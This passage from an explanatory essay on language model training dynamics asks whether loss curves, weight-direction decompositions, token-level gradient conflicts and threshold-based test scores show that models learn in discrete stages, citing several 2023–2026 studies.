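| One skill at a time, grammar first | 0.5 bits | 500 complete | none begun |
| One skill at a time, in mixed order | 0.5 bits | 250 complete | 250 complete |
| All skills gradually | 0.5 bits | 500 half complete | 500 half complete |

In the first two cases, the model suddenly learns a new skill every 10 steps, but each drop in loss is only a thousandth of the total, too small to see on a chart. The three loss curves look the same from beginning to end, even though the first model goes through two completely distinct stages, the second learns suddenly but without stages, and the third learns neither suddenly nor in stages. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence for or against the stage claim. The theories of quanta and of sequential feature recovery use the same effect, with unequal skills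 that produce a power law.

Gradual learning can also look sudden when loss is plotted on a logarithmic time axis, which researchers often use because so much happens early in training. Suppose the excess loss shrinks by 0.1% at every step. About 90% of it is left after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. If the axis runs to a million steps, nearly the whole fall takes up less than a third of the width and looks like an abrupt transition.

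### Breakthroughs that the average hides

Researchers can learn more by taking the average apart. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divided the loss in two ways, by token and by direction in the space of the model's weights. For a small training step, the change in the loss on token $x$ is approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b (b\cdot g_x)(b\cdot \Delta\theta),$$

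where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss on that token, and each $b$ is one direction. A token's loss might fall by 0.3 bits through movement in one direction and rise by 0.2 through movement in another, though an ordinary curve would show only the net fall of 0.1. The researchers chose directions in which the loss surface curves strongly, and added a correction for the curvature. Then they grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

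The researchers tested the method, which splits the loss by direction, on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 247 + 138, the model has to carry a 1 from the last column to get the tens digit right. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they involved a carry. Even in the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% when the loss was split by direction. In 35.5% of the groups made by splitting the loss, the main breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had such a late breakthrough.

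They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Many of the groups matched a grammatical construction, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along some directions, a group's loss fell suddenly while its ordinary loss curve was smooth.

The 35.5% is weaker evidence of suddenness than it seems. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's slope changes most, and every curve has such a moment, even a gradual one. The percentage therefore shows that some learning took place late, while the claim that it was sudden depends on the shapes of the curves they plot. They also left out tokens whose loss rose along the direction in question, which on average removed more than half of the Wikipedia tokens.

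Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough happens when a model learns a naturally discrete concept, one it either knows or does not. Even if they are right, their results fit the second row of the table better than the first, because the breakthroughs they found concern narrow constructions and happen at different times. For learning to come in stages, many breakthroughs of a similar level would have to happen at about the same time. The method has so far worked only on small models, partly because it needs closely spaced checkpoints.

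### A slowdown caused by conflicting tokens

In one direction of the Wikipedia model's weights, the loss fell on phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France", while it rose on similar phrases that were items in a list, and at other times the reverse happened. Conflicts like this could explain a bend that appears early in the loss curves of many language models. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied it in their own models with 14 to 472 million parameters and in two OLMo models. On logarithmic scales, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight lines. After the bend at step $t_d$, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

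$$L_T \approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d},$$

where $L_d$ is the loss at the bend and $r_d$ is the rate of improvement afterwards. The last column of the table follows from $r_d$.

| Model | Step of the bend | Loss at the bend | Fall in loss from doubling the steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.9% |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 2.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 2.3% |
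| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 3.6% |

A supporter of the staged account might say that the model has finished the easy levels at the bend and is starting on a harder one. Mircea and colleagues offer a different explanation. Progress can slow down because the loss on each token changes less, or because improvements on some tokens cancel against losses on others. They separated the two with the formula

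$$|\Delta L| = M(1-D),$$

where $M$ is the average size of the change per token and $D$ is the share that cancels. If the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 1 on another, $M$ is 2, $D$ is 0.5, and the average loss falls by 1.

During the slowdown, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower, and $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it 10 times slower. The cancellation came mainly from gradients that pointed in opposite directions, so a weight change that helped one token harmed another. The loss surface became flatter, which is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that the training steps had become too large for an increasingly steep surface.

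So in models trained on ordinary text, the loss curve can bend sharply for a reason with no obvious connection to abstraction. What the model learns might still change at that point. For instance, the conflicts might become severe once a model has exhausted patterns that help with nearly every token, such as word frequencies. The measurements show how the losses on different tokens interact, but not which patterns produce those interactions. Mircea and colleagues also note that they measured gradients at single steps, whereas the cancellation in the loss seems to depend on how several steps interact.

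The comparison of model sizes also bears on whether lower loss means more abstract representations. The 144-million-parameter model's loss was 0.15 lower than the 78-million-parameter model's at step 32, and 0.12 lower at step 8,192. At step 32, models are still learning word frequencies, so the larger model's early advantage can hardly come from more abstract representations. Its later advantage is about as large but could have a different source.

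### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Test scores give a more dramatic impression than loss curves, because some abilities seem to appear from nowhere. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from scores with a threshold, such as accuracy. The task with 1,000 steps was an extreme case, and a shorter answer shows what the loss does in the meantime. Suppose the answer has five tokens, all of which must be right, and a model's chance of getting each one right improves steadily:

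| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answers right | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.00 bits |
| 60% | 8% | 0.74 bits |
| 70% | 17% | 0.51 bits |
| 80% | 33% | 0.32 bits |
| 90% | 59% | 0.15 bits |

Accuracy hardly changes at first and then rises sharply, while the fall in loss gradually slows, even though the model works the same way throughout. This is a strong objection to inferring stages from accuracy alone.

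The choice of score can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, but it does not explain every jump. Chen and colleagues still found both transitions when they repeated their analysis with continuous scores, and when they plotted the scores against the size of the model's weights instead of the number of training steps. Du and colleagues, who trained larger models, also still found the threshold at a loss of about 2.2 when they used continuous scores. It is uncertain how many of the jumps in large models come from the choice of score, and finding out requires a continuous score for each task. Even a continuous score can hide a sudden change if it averages over many different skills.

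### Boundaries that depend on the measure

If large models went through general stages, different measures should show boundaries at about the same steps. In the Pythia models, they agree only in part. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measures of the internal states of Pythia-1.4B jump together between steps 256 and 512, and interprets this as a phase transition. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses another measure, based on probes. The average of this measure in Pythia-410M is 67% higher after step 256 than before, but it shows no significant break in Pythia-1.4B, where the other two measures jump.

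These checkpoints are also too far apart to show whether a change between two of them was gradual or sudden. There is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so a gradual change that took 200 steps in that interval would look like a jump.

A much later boundary appears in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), which tracked the extremely large activation values that distort feature dictionaries. In the early and late layers of Pythia models of every size, these values grew for about 60,000 steps and then declined. The paper suggests a two-stage process but calls it poorly understood, and no evidence yet links the turning point to a new kind of prediction or skill. The early boundary has better support, because the models' features and predictions both change markedly within roughly the first 1,000 steps. But it only separates simple word statistics from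 everything learned later. Branwen's list would also need boundaries between grammar, meaning and reasoning.
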